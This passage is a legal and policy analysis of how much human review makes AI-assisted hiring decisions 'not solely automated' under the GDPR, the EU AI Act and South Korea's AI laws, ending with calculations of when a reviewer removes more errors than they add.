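Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents.

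An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If a recruiter really makes the decision, the applicant keeps the GDPR's general rights, such as access to personal data and correction of mistakes, but loses the protection of Article 22.

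In guidelines revised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. The review must be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities also advised organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessment.

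On this reading, Article 22 would still apply to the 10,000 decisions after 28 hours of ten-second reviews, because a recruiter can't consider all the relevant data about an applicant in ten seconds. It probably would not apply if the recruiter spent three minutes on each application and regularly kept people whom the tool would reject. The one-minute quota is less clear, and the answer depends on how much of an application the recruiter can usefully read in that time.

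The same guidelines suggest a more open course. The authorities accept that an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. Suppose the employer in the hiring case could rely on this, rejected 9,500 people automatically and told them how to ask for a human review. If 5 per cent asked and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take about 158 hours, slightly less than the 167 hours that the one-minute quota requires, and the reviewer would have time to read the files. But the other 95 per cent would get no review, including people who did not realise that anything had gone wrong.

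### A score can already be the decision

The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it refused to give details, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

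The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the referring court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges were concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could refuse to explain its score and the bank did not know how it was calculated.

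*SCHUFA* makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer, because the article can still apply to the step before the review. The ruling fits some hiring tools better than others. A company that builds its own database of job seekers and sells scores to employers is in a position much like SCHUFA's. If an employer instead runs the tool on its own applicants and the software company only processes the data on its behalf, the employer controls both the score and the rejection. An applicant could still argue that the score is the real decision, but the employer could reply that there is no gap in legal protection to close, because one organisation is responsible for both steps.

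It is also unclear when a recruiter "draws strongly" on a score. If the recruiter follows 99 per cent of the tool's recommendations, the recruiter may be deferring to it, or the tool may be right about nearly all of the applications. What the recruiter read before agreeing is better evidence than the percentage, which is consistent with both explanations.

The European Commission takes a similar approach to AI that manages workers after hiring. Its draft treats a system as intended "to make decisions" even when a person formally decides, if that person relies significantly on the system's output. Such reliance helps to make the tool high-risk under the AI Act, whereas under the GDPR it gives the affected person rights against a particular decision.

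### What the Amsterdam court wanted to know about Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The lower court had accepted in 2021 Uber's argument that members of its risk team had examined the cases, but the court of appeal found that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and level of knowledge, and had not heard the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

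The same court ordered Ola to give drivers information about its automated use of data such as fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. In both cases, the company had to do more than assert that people were involved or that its methods were secret.

The Uber ruling is especially useful for the hiring case because the court looked at who the reviewers were and what they did. An employer that relied on its recruiter's review would need to explain the recruiter's knowledge and show how the review could have changed the result. A log of 10,000 confirmations would show only that someone had clicked to confirm. The judgment binds only the parties, however, so another court might accept weaker evidence.

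In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned this standard into a practical tool with questions for organisations about the people who intervene, the technology and its design, the process, and governance. In the hiring case, the employer would have to ask whether the recruiter knows enough to disagree with the hiring tool, whether the screen steers the recruiter towards "confirm", whether there is time to read, and whether anyone checks how the reviews work in practice. The authority's questions are not binding and set no minimum review time or number of overrides. They are still more helpful than the word "solely", because an employer can answer them before it rejects anyone.

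On 19 November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may take solely automated decisions. A decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could also have taken it. The employer could more easily automate openly and would have less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, but more applicants would get human review only if they asked for it after being rejected. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which did not change Article 22. The current wording continues to apply unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

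### In Korea the recruiter can affect both laws

South Korea's counterpart to Article 22 is Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024. It covers decisions that a "completely automated" system, including one that uses AI, makes by processing personal information. A person may refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, and may ask for an explanation. Unless it has a justifiable reason not to, the organisation must then take measures such as not applying the decision, having a person reconsider it, or explaining it. It must also publish its criteria and procedures for automated decisions.

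The right to refuse does not apply where the organisation relies on consent, a legal provision or the needs of a contract. An applicant who ticked a consent box may therefore be able to demand an explanation of a rejection but not to refuse it.

"Completely automated" raises the same question as "solely". The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces the Act, gives hiring as an example. Article 37-2 applies if a company rejects applicants on the result of an AI interview alone, but not if a personnel committee with the power to decide actually makes the decision and only consults the AI's results. The word "actually" matters because a committee that approved a list of 9,500 rejections in one afternoon would have the power to decide but could hardly have decided each case.

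The definition of high-impact AI in Korea's AI Basic Act does not require the system to act alone. But the Ministry of Science and ICT's January 2026 guidelines on classifying high-impact AI cover hiring systems only if they are fully automated. On the ministry's reading, a human final decision therefore affects how a hiring system is classified, unlike in the EU. If a recruiter makes that decision, the software company can argue that its tool is not high-impact and that it has no duty of human supervision.

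This interpretation is open to challenge because the statute contains no such limit. A tool that ranks 10,000 people can significantly affect their chances even if a recruiter gives final approval. Under the ministry's reading, the operators' duties don't apply to software that only assists people, but a test that counted any human confirmation would also exempt tools whose users always accept their output.

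The two Korean laws also place their duties on different companies. As the ministry reads the AI Basic Act, the employer is only a user and has no operator duties. Under the Personal Information Protection Act, the employer is responsible for its applicants' data, so Article 37-2 binds it directly. If a recruiter's involvement takes the tool outside both rules, the employer no longer has to explain an automated decision to the applicant, and the software company no longer has to provide supervision. General data protection and employment law still apply.

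### Constitutive and corrective reviewers

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a possible explanation for why Article 22 and Article 14 treat reviewers so differently. They call a human in the loop *constitutive*, because every decision must pass through that person, and a human on the loop *corrective*, because that person can intervene.

A small change to the software can turn one role into the other. Suppose the tool waits for the recruiter to confirm each rejection, and the employer then changes the setting so that the tool sends every rejection after 24 hours unless the recruiter stops it. The recruiter might read the same applications as before, but for Baum and Laux the role has changed in kind, because the rejections now go out even if the recruiter is ill. Article 22 probably applies to any rejection that the recruiter never opened, since only the tool contributed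 to it. Article 14 allows either setting if it suits the risks.

Baum and Laux argue that the test under Article 22, as worded, is whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas the test under Article 14 is whether a human was effective as an overseer. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene when needed, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A recruiter who confirms everything at a glance is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it. A well-prepared person who can stop a system that runs by itself may protect people better.

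The contrast describes the wording of Article 22 well, but it is much less accurate about how authorities and courts have applied it. The 2018 guidelines require reviewers to have authority, competence and real influence, and the Amsterdam court asked about the reviewers' knowledge, so both tests require much more than presence. The two laws still differ in what follows from a good review. If a recruiter really makes the decision, the special protection of Article 22 no longer applies, whereas under the AI Act the same recruiter helps the employer comply and the tool remains high-risk.

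Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always a corrective role. This is in tension with Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. They would answer that one person can both confirm results and oversee the system, which they accept but regard as a risk. A recruiter who has to confirm rejections to keep the hiring process moving may find it hard to step back and question the tool. They suggest having a structurally independent person look for wider patterns. In the hiring case, a colleague outside the recruiting team could compare rejection rates across groups and check whether the recruiter ever disagrees with the tool.

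The table applies the four rules to the hiring tool. It assumes that the tool scores each applicant and recommends whom to reject.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | The tool rejects applicants by itself | The recruiter confirms at a glance | The recruiter reads each application and decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III (enacted, applies from 2 December 2027) | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk, because the tool still evaluates applicants |
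| GDPR, Article 22 (applies) | Covered; the employer needs an exception and must provide safeguards | Probably still covered, because the review is not meaningful | Probably not covered, unless the score in effect decides |
| Korean Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 (applies) | Covered; the applicant can ask for an explanation and sometimes refuse the decision | Disputable, because nobody may actually have decided | Not covered |
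| Korean AI Basic Act, high-impact status (applies; the ministry's guidelines are not binding) | Can be high-impact, with duties for the software company and any reseller | May fall outside the category, depending on what counts as a human decision | Not high-impact on the ministry's reading |

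## The Korean duty of human management and supervision

Article 34(1)4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI to provide human management and supervision. The Act has applied since 22 January 2026, but neither it nor its Enforcement Decree specifies what a supervisor must be able to do. The Ministry of Science and ICT describes this in a technical notice, which the minister may only recommend, and in a non-binding guideline. The binding duty is therefore only to arrange some human supervision, publish the supervisor's name and contact details, and keep evidence for five years.

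### Two binding layers and two advisory ones

Article 34(1) applies to AI business operators that provide high-impact AI, or products and services that use it. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* lists their duties in English as risk management, a plan for explaining results, user protection, human supervision, and documents that record these measures. The presidential council for AI strategy can add more duties.

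The Decree, the notice and the Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties (*고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*) set out the details. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the National Information Society Agency published practical guidelines for operators on the day the Act took effect.

| Layer | What it adds on supervision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 34(1)4 | Operators must provide human management and supervision | Binding |
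| Enforcement Decree, Article 27 | Operators must publish the supervisor's name and contact details and keep evidence for five years | Binding |
| Technical notice, Article 7 | Criteria for intervention, a means of intervention, regular inspection, education and training | The minister may recommend compliance |
| Operator guideline, section 3.4 | Explanations, checklists, a template and examples | Not binding |

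Article 34(2) lets the minister set out specific measures in a notice and recommend that operators follow them. An operator does not breach the Act merely by departing from the notice, even though the notice lists things that operators "must" do and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes measures of this kind as requirements.

Suppose a software company sells a hiring tool that nobody can pause. The ministry would have to argue that the tool entirely lacks the human supervision that Article 34(1)4 requires. That argument would be strong, but it would be much harder to make against a company that inspects its tool every three months instead of every month.

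The government promulgated an amendment to the Act on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. Parts of the amendment were due to apply from 21 July, together with changes to the Decree. The law firm Shin & Kim describes changes that include a wider definition of people who have difficulty using AI and a scheme for AI products in public procurement, neither of which concerns supervision. The ministry's guideline quotes Article 27 of the Decree as it stood before these changes, so an operator should check the article's current text before relying on the quotation.

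### A published name and five years of records

Under Article 27(1) of the Decree, an operator must display information at its offices or on its website, including the main content of its plans for managing risk and explaining results, its user protection plan, and the name and contact details of the person who manages and supervises the high-impact AI. The operator may leave out trade secrets, but a supervisor's name will rarely be one.

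The EU's AI Act will require an employer to assign overseers under Article 26, but not to tell the public who they are. The Korean rule gives outsiders a particular person to contact and prevents an operator from claiming that "the team" supervises a system when nobody in the team has accepted the task.

The Decree does not require the named person to have any particular competence, authority or amount of time. If the software company has 50 customers and each uses the tool on 10,000 applications, one supervisor is responsible for a tool that has assessed 500,000 applications. That person can watch the overall rejection rate and perhaps pause the tool, but can read only a tiny share of the applications. If the supervisor cannot even pause the tool, publishing their name mainly gives people someone to blame.

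Article 27(2) requires operators to keep evidence of all their measures for five years, on paper or electronically. For supervision, this evidence could include inspection sheets, training records and logs of interventions. The Decree does not expressly require operators to count how often people changed the system's results, although that figure would show much more about the supervision than a signed plan would.

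Under the notice, operators should record their measures in a "safety and trust document." They can refer to existing internal documents instead of rewriting them, and a developer and a reseller can prepare the document together. The ministry expects operators to show the document, without trade secrets, to users and the minister on request.

### Relying on the developer or on another law

Many high-impact systems reach their customers through a second company, the using operator. Article 27(3) of the Decree treats the using operator as having taken the risk management, explanation and user protection measures in items 1 to 3 of Article 34(1) if the operator that supplied the system has already taken them.

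Human supervision is item 4 and keeping documents is item 5, so the exemption covers neither. A reseller of the hiring tool can rely on the software company's risk management, but it must arrange its own supervision, publish its own supervisor's name and keep its own documents.

The exemption ends if the using operator makes a major functional change. Under the ministry's guideline, a change is major if the system is no longer recognisably the same, considering its performance, safety, purpose, context of use and reliability. A reseller that turned a tool for searching CVs into one that rejects applicants would probably lose the exemption. A company that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model counts as a developing operator in its own right.

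To supervise a system well, the reseller needs to know where the system tends to fail. Article 27(4) lets the reseller ask the developer for the material it needs to fulfil its duties, but the developer only has to make an effort to cooperate. The reseller's supervisor could therefore be responsible for a system whose known faults the developer has not fully disclosed. The EU Act is stricter on a similar point, since it requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier.

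Under Article 34(3), an operator can also fulfil a duty under the AI Basic Act by taking equivalent measures under another law, in the way the Decree prescribes. This can in principle include the supervision duty, because Article 34(3) refers to every item in Article 34(1). Annex 1 to the Decree lists the cases that qualify.

The guideline's comparisons with other laws are separate from that annex, and similarity to another law does not by itself exempt an operator. For supervision, the ministry mentions Article 53 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, under which the labour minister can order corrective measures. The ministry sees a similar principle there because people intervene to prevent accidents caused by automated systems.

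### What Article 7 of the notice asks for

Two of the four items in Article 7 concern the system's development. The operator should establish *criteria for intervention*, so that people know in advance when to step in. It should provide a *means of intervention*, such as an emergency stop, that lets a person halt the system or change its operation immediately.

The ministry suggests that a system could raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold and then prompt a person to review or approve the result. For a general-purpose chatbot, the criterion can be as broad as harm to people or society, with narrower criteria such as hate speech added for the particular service. An operator that uses an open-source model may not be able to set precise criteria based on the model's internal state, so the ministry advises it to look for abnormal outputs.

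The using operator should have the authority and tools to pause or correct the system, and logs that help identify what went wrong. The guideline is less strict than the notice about the emergency stop, which it describes as a function that operators "can consider".

The other two items apply while the system is in use. *Regular inspection* should detect errors and declining performance. *Education and training* should help people better understand what the system covers and how well it performs. The developer trains the using operator, which in turn trains its users.

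The ministry illustrates training with the example of Genesis Lab, a Korean company that sells a tool for assessing video interviews. The company regularly surveyed and interviewed applicants and its clients' HR managers. Surveys can show what people misunderstand about the tool, but they do not teach an HR manager to recognise a wrong assessment.

The ministry also says that the operator can choose to intervene constantly or only in exceptional cases, depending on the risk, and that nobody has to watch the system 24 hours a day. It allows the operator to appoint existing staff, who may have other duties, instead of hiring new AI safety specialists, provided that the operator has clearly defined their authority to intervene immediately and the criteria for doing so.

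These answers are sensible for a small company, but they don't specify the most important quantity, which is the amount of supervision. The ministry makes authority and criteria essential but sets no minimum for time or staffing, so an employee who supervises the tool for an hour a week could satisfy both answers.

The guideline also distinguishes three degrees of human involvement, taken from an international standard and a World Economic Forum guide. A human in the loop decides with the system's help, as in medical diagnosis. A "human over the loop" is roughly the same as a human on the loop, as with satellite navigation. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes, as with product recommendations. The ministry does not specify which degree a high-impact system needs.

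### Thresholds in the template and the hiring example

The ministry supplies a template for the safety and trust document and a completed version for a fictional hiring system called AI-Career. Both contain criteria for intervention, but the numbers in them are only examples, and each operator has to set its own.

| Source | Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | The result falls below a safety threshold | An image scores 85 per cent and the threshold is 95 per cent | A person adjusts the sensitivity or the threshold |
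| Template | The system states that it does not know | It reports that the data do not allow a decision | A person writes the answer, which the operator also uses for retraining |
| Template | A large financial loss is possible | A transaction of 1 billion won or more is about to go ahead | A person checks the result and approves it |
| AI-Career | Confidence is below the threshold | The confidence score is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.80 | The system displays the score with a "low confidence" notice |
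| AI-Career | The system cannot find sentences that support its result | It fails to highlight any evidence | The system omits the evidence and sends staff an error message |
| AI-Career | Results differ too much between groups | The gap in pass rates between women and men exceeds the limit | The company re-examines the group's results together and adjusts the model or its criteria |

In the template, the rule for large transactions puts a human in the loop because the transaction waits for approval. The response to a low image score provides much weaker oversight. Someone who lowers the threshold from 95 to 80 per cent lets the image through without examining it, along with every later image that scores above 80.

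AI-Career reviews CVs and cover letters, conducts interviews and makes the final decision automatically, without confirmation by a recruiter. It analyses an applicant's gaze, posture and speech as well as the text of the answers. This is consistent with the ministry's view that hiring tools are high-impact only if fully automated, but the example therefore cannot show what a good review by a recruiter would look like.

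When AI-Career has low confidence in a result, it still delivers the result with a notice to the customer, and the example does not require anyone to read the application again. If 800 of 10,000 applications fell below the confidence threshold, reading each for three minutes would take 40 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000, so an employer could feasibly review every flagged case. That review would still miss applicants whom the system wrongly rejected with high confidence.

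The guideline describes a better model, from a British health service agency. The agency used Amazon software to extract text from about 54 million paper prescriptions and other documents a month. When the software's confidence fell below a threshold, a person checked the document and corrected the text. These reviewers had an easier task than a recruiter because they could compare the extracted text with the original document, while a recruiter has no such record of whether an applicant would have done the job well.

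The rule on group differences is the only AI-Career trigger that leads someone to reconsider results. The company checks fairness once a month, so a woman whom the tool rejects on the second day may wait four weeks before anyone notices the pattern, and by then the employer may have filled the job. Applicants can also object and ask for a human expert to review their case, but this helps only those who realise that something has gone wrong. The company trains its customers once a year in handling objections.

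Some parts of the example are hard to reconcile. Under the instructions, customers may not use the system's output as the sole ground for rejecting someone, yet the system makes the final decision. The measure called "automatic stop" is only a request that the customer review the results, and it does not stop the system. The checklist at the end confirms that the using operator can pause the system, but the section on supervision describes no way to do so. The example names eight people and their roles but does not identify which of them, if any, is the supervisor whose name the Decree requires the company to publish. An operator that copied the example could complete every form without having anyone who was clearly able to stop the system.

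### What the Korean text leaves out of Article 14

The ministry used the EU Act as one of three main references for its guideline, which includes a table of the EU provisions that correspond to the Korean supervision duty. Of the five abilities listed in Article 14(4), the table includes only those in points (a) and (e). Two of the other three have at least a partial equivalent elsewhere.

| EU AI Act, Article 14(4) (enacted, applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027) | Korean notice and guideline (in effect, but advisory) |
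|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Regular inspection and training |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | No equivalent |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Covered under the separate duty to explain results |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | A person should be able to check and correct results |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system safely | Emergency stop or another immediate means |

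The rest of the ministry's guideline does not mention automation bias either. The closest passage, in the chapter on explaining results, describes how the software company Notion warns customers that its AI may be out of date, so that they do not simply trust its output. The ministry does not extend this advice to people who supervise high-impact AI.

In a checklist at the back, the ministry marks which of 69 questions from an existing Korean guide to trustworthy AI relate to operators' legal duties. One question is whether the developer has checked for bias caused by the user interface and the way people interact with the system. The ministry marks it as unrelated to those duties, explaining that such items still matter for trustworthy AI but are too specific to be legal obligations.

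That explanation is not very convincing for supervision. A screen that displays a large red "reject" beside a small link to the CV can influence every decision a reviewer makes. A question about screen design would be no more specific than the guideline's question about whether staff can view logs in real time. An operator can cover automation bias in its training, since the notice asks for training on the system's performance. But an operator that follows the guideline closely could explain every known fault of the tool without warning staff that they may overlook those faults when busy.

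The government has since recognised the wider problem in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (관계부처 합동, 2026), a set of AI ethics principles that several ministries issued jointly on 21 August. The principles list excessive reliance on AI and weaker human autonomy as concerns for individuals, but this general statement about society does not add automation bias to the supervision duty.

Korean law requires supervision from both developing and using operators, but has no counterpart to Article 26 of the EU AI Act for an organisation that only uses the system for its own decisions.

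### Are the employer, the hospital and the bank only "users"?

The ministry interprets the law to mean that the employer in the hiring case is a user and has no operator duties. English summaries can obscure this. Shin & Kim translate "using operator" as "AI deployer", which is what EU law would call the employer. However, they define the term as someone who provides AI products or services to others.

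Another Shin & Kim note, *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), illustrates the distinction with two companies. One offers the public a writing service based on AI models and may be a using operator. The other makes its own videos with OpenAI's Sora and is only a user. An employer that uses an AI tool to select staff resembles the second company. The consequences for other people are very different, however, because an applicant cannot ignore a rejection the way a viewer can ignore a bad video.

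The ministry's guideline does not apply its own distinction consistently. One of its questions comes from a company that bought a system and "simply" operates it. The ministry answers that using operators also need a plan for managing risks during operation, which implies that such a buyer is an operator. The guideline also equates using operators with corporate customers, and AI-Career surveys its customers under that heading. But the Genesis Lab example describes both applicants and clients' HR managers as users.

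These passages support different answers for different organisations.

| Organisation with a bought-in tool | Why it may be only a user | Why it may be a using operator |
|---|---|---|
| Employer that screens applicants | It receives the tool, and applicants receive no AI product | The guideline's answer to buyers who only operate a system |
| Hospital that uses a diagnostic tool | Doctors receive the tool, and patients receive medical care | It could be offering patients an AI-based diagnosis as part of that care |
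| Bank that assesses loans | It uses the tool for its own lending decisions | The template describes a loan refusal as affecting the system's "user", which suggests that the borrower receives the service |

The argument for treating the bank as an operator is the strongest, particularly if customers apply through an app that assesses them automatically. The template has a human expert approve such a loan decision, which would make little sense if the company responsible for the document had no role in lending. The argument is not conclusive, because the template and the Act use different Korean words for "user". The employer fits the definition of a user best, because its applicants do not normally receive an AI service from anyone.

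The government favours a narrow reading mainly because of cost. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported in September 2025 that "minimum necessary regulation" guided the draft Decree. If every organisation that used a high-impact tool counted as an operator, a company with ten employees that bought screening software would have to write a risk plan, publish a supervisor's name and keep records for five years. The software company knows more about the tool and can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Data protection and employment law still bind the employer.

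Critics thought the draft left too much out. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, described the debate as one between "effectively unregulated" and "detrimental to competitiveness". The critics' argument is particularly strong for supervision. A software company can explain its model and test its data before it sells the tool, but it cannot see that an ambiguous job advertisement led the tool to reject one customer's best applicants. The employer could see this but has no duty to look for it.

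The Decree gives the critics some indirect support. It allows a reseller to rely on the developer's risk management, explanations and user protection, but not on its supervision. The Decree gives no reason, but a plausible one is that someone close to the system's use has to supervise it. If so, it is odd to require supervision from the reseller but not from the employer, who is closer to that use.

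The ministry's concern about small companies is reasonable, but it doesn't justify exempting every user. The legislature could give employers, hospitals and banks only the supervision duty and leave the technical documents to the developer. It could also exempt organisations below a certain size. Either option would burden users much less than full operator status and would still oblige a large bank to appoint someone who could reverse a wrong refusal.

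Until then, the software company can close part of the gap by contractually requiring customers to review flagged applications and send their recruiters to its training courses. The guideline encourages operators to train users, but it does not require customers to attend the training or apply it. A software company that insisted on careful review might also lose business to a competitor that did not.

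In October 2025 the technology trade association CCIA (2025) also asked the ministry for clearer roles, though for different reasons. It wanted the duties of developers separated from those of deployers, and proposed that "user" should mean the person who ultimately receives the product or service, not a company that builds AI into its own services. This would make it easier to classify a bank with an AI-based loan app as an operator. It would help less in classifying an employer that runs a finished tool internally and offers no service to its applicants.

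The ministry was still working on revisions to the Act in August 2026, when the software industry association BSA (2026) asked it to postpone a separate notice on AI safety until the revisions were complete. The amendments that the presidential council has requested could bring the employer within the law. They would improve the recruiter's position only if they also placed the supervision duty on deployers, because an applicant's right to an explanation would not by itself require anyone to check the tool's decisions.

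## When a reviewer removes more errors than they add

A recruiter who checks a hiring tool can fail by confirming a wrong rejection or overriding a right one. Neither the EU nor the Korean rules limit how often either error may happen. For yes-or-no decisions, a short calculation shows whether review leaves fewer errors than the tool would make alone.

### The error rate after review

Suppose the tool recommends rejecting 10,000 applicants and the recruiter reviews every recommendation. A recommendation is wrong if the applicant deserved an interview, and an override gives the applicant one. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong. The correct-override rate, h, is the share of wrong recommendations that the recruiter overrides, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that the recruiter overrides.

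The recruiter misses a share 1 − h of the wrong outputs, which leaves errors in e(1 − h) of all cases. Right outputs make up 1 − e of the cases, and the recruiter turns a share f of them into new errors. Therefore:

error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review removes eh and adds (1 − e)f, so it reduces errors only if eh is greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by ef gives the condition:

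h/f > (1 − e)/e

If the tool makes 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, the recruiter must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to remove more errors than they add.

Take a recruiter who overrides 40 per cent of wrong rejections and 3 per cent of right ones.

| | Tool wrong in 20% of cases | Tool wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 2,000 | 500 |
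| Errors the recruiter removes (40% of the wrong outputs) | 800 | 200 |
| Errors the recruiter adds (3% of the right outputs) | 240 | 285 |
| Errors after review | 1,440 | 585 |

The recruiter is equally careful in both columns. With the better tool, they have fewer errors to catch and more right outputs to spoil. Their ratio h/f is about 13, above the 4 they need with the weaker tool but below the 19 they need with the better one. They break even when the tool is wrong in about 7 per cent of cases.

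*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives essentially the same condition in a form that is easier to check. When people overrule the AI, they must be right more often than wrong. The recruiter's overrides are right 77 per cent of the time with the weaker tool and 41 per cent with the better one. An employer can therefore find out whether review reduces errors by having an expert re-examine a sample of overrides. To learn how many errors remain, it must also sample the confirmations.

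*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) suggests that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes when people and AI decide together. The calculation supports a narrower claim. Review of the better tool adds more errors than it removes, but the employer still ends up with 585 errors, compared with 1,440 with the weaker tool. Even if the recruiter caught none of the better tool's errors and kept overriding 3 per cent of its right outputs, the total would be only 785. A recruiter who still caught 40 per cent of errors would have to override more than 12 per cent of the right outputs to do worse than with the weaker tool.

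This assumes that h stays the same when the tool improves. It may well fall, because a better tool makes fewer of the obvious mistakes. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with 801 untrained people and four commercial face recognition algorithms. Each person judged 12 pairs of photographs, nine of which showed different people whom the algorithm would have matched at some security setting. Reviewers caught some of these false matches, but were less likely to catch those that the algorithm would still have made at stricter settings. They did not see the algorithm's decisions, so trust in the algorithm cannot explain the decline. The researchers chose the most similar faces in each range, so reviewers might do better on ordinary cases.

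If the recruiter's h fell to 20 per cent with the better hiring tool, 685 errors would remain instead of 585. Edakoth and colleagues also found that reviewers did better with some algorithms than with others of comparable accuracy, so an employer cannot work out h from a vendor's accuracy figures.

### When one kind of error is worse than the other

Counting errors treats a wrong rejection and a pointless interview as equally bad. Most people would not. If M is the cost of a wrong rejection and A the cost of a false override, review is worth having, leaving aside the reviewer's time, when:

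ehM > (1 − e)fA

With the better tool, the recruiter reinstates 200 suitable applicants and adds 285 pointless interviews. Review is worthwhile if a wrong rejection is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a pointless interview. If it is five times as bad, the total harm falls from 2,500 units to 1,785, although errors rise from 500 to 585.

Review also takes time. At one minute per application and one hour per interview, the employer spends about 167 hours on review and 285 on pointless interviews, or roughly 2.3 hours for each suitable applicant rescued. With the weaker tool, the figure is about half an hour. An employer might reasonably accept either figure, but it loses the time spent on interviews, while the applicant suffers most of the harm from a wrong rejection. If the employer considers only its own budget, it may give up review too early. The EU Act's aim of reducing risks to fundamental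 rights is a reason to give the applicant's loss more weight.

More suspicious checking can also do more harm than good. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example in which the overseers are language models, not people. When these overseers received a detailed record of the steps behind each output, they missed no errors, compared with 1.4 per cent without the record. But the share of correct work they wrongly flagged rose from 39 to 60 per cent. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that, with equal numbers of correct and flawed items, the detailed record is worthwhile only if a missed error does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

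### Sensitivity and response bias

A low h can mean that the recruiter cannot recognise wrong rejections, or that they have doubts but rarely act on them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, a framework for judgements based on uncertain evidence, to tell these explanations apart. The theory distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, which is how readily they report an error when the evidence seems to them to have a given strength.

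In the hiring case, the recruiter doubts each of the tool's recommendations to some degree. Wrong rejections look more doubtful on average, but some right ones look doubtful too. The recruiter overrides when the doubt exceeds a personal threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both h and f. To raise h without raising f, the recruiter needs greater sensitivity, for example from seeing the full CV instead of only a score.

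The standard measures are:

sensitivity: d′ = z(h) − z(f)

response bias: c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With an h of 40 per cent and an f of 3 per cent, d′ is about 1.6 and c about 1.1. The positive c means the recruiter is reluctant to override. The next table keeps d′ the same and changes the threshold.

| Recruiter's threshold | h | f | Errors after review, weaker tool (2,000 before) | Errors after review, better tool (500 before) |
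|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides readily | 64% | 10% | 1,520 | 1,130 |
| Overrides as in the first example | 40% | 3% | 1,440 | 585 |
| Overrides only on strong evidence | 24% | 1% | 1,600 | 475 |

So an employer that buys a better tool should ask its recruiter to demand stronger evidence before overriding it. The gain is small, because even the best possible threshold would leave about 460 of the better tool's 500 errors. A larger improvement would require greater sensitivity.

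The table also shows why an auditor who knew only a recruiter's override rate could not tell whether the recruiter was reducing errors or adding them. The most reluctant recruiter overrides about 2 per cent of the better tool's recommendations and slightly reduces its errors. Someone who picked the same number of rejections at random would raise the errors to about 690.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that a tool's design can shift a person's threshold without a significant change in sensitivity. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, and those who knew more about the task shifted as much as the rest. Overall accuracy did not differ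 significantly between the groups, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the change. The participants were solving puzzles rather than overseeing a system that affects other people, so the size of the effect may be different at work.

Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to unfair outputs, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A provider and an employer may reasonably choose different standards, as in the earlier example of the 80 per cent threshold, and measuring sensitivity cannot show which one is right.

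### Clinicians who cleared the bar and clinicians who did not

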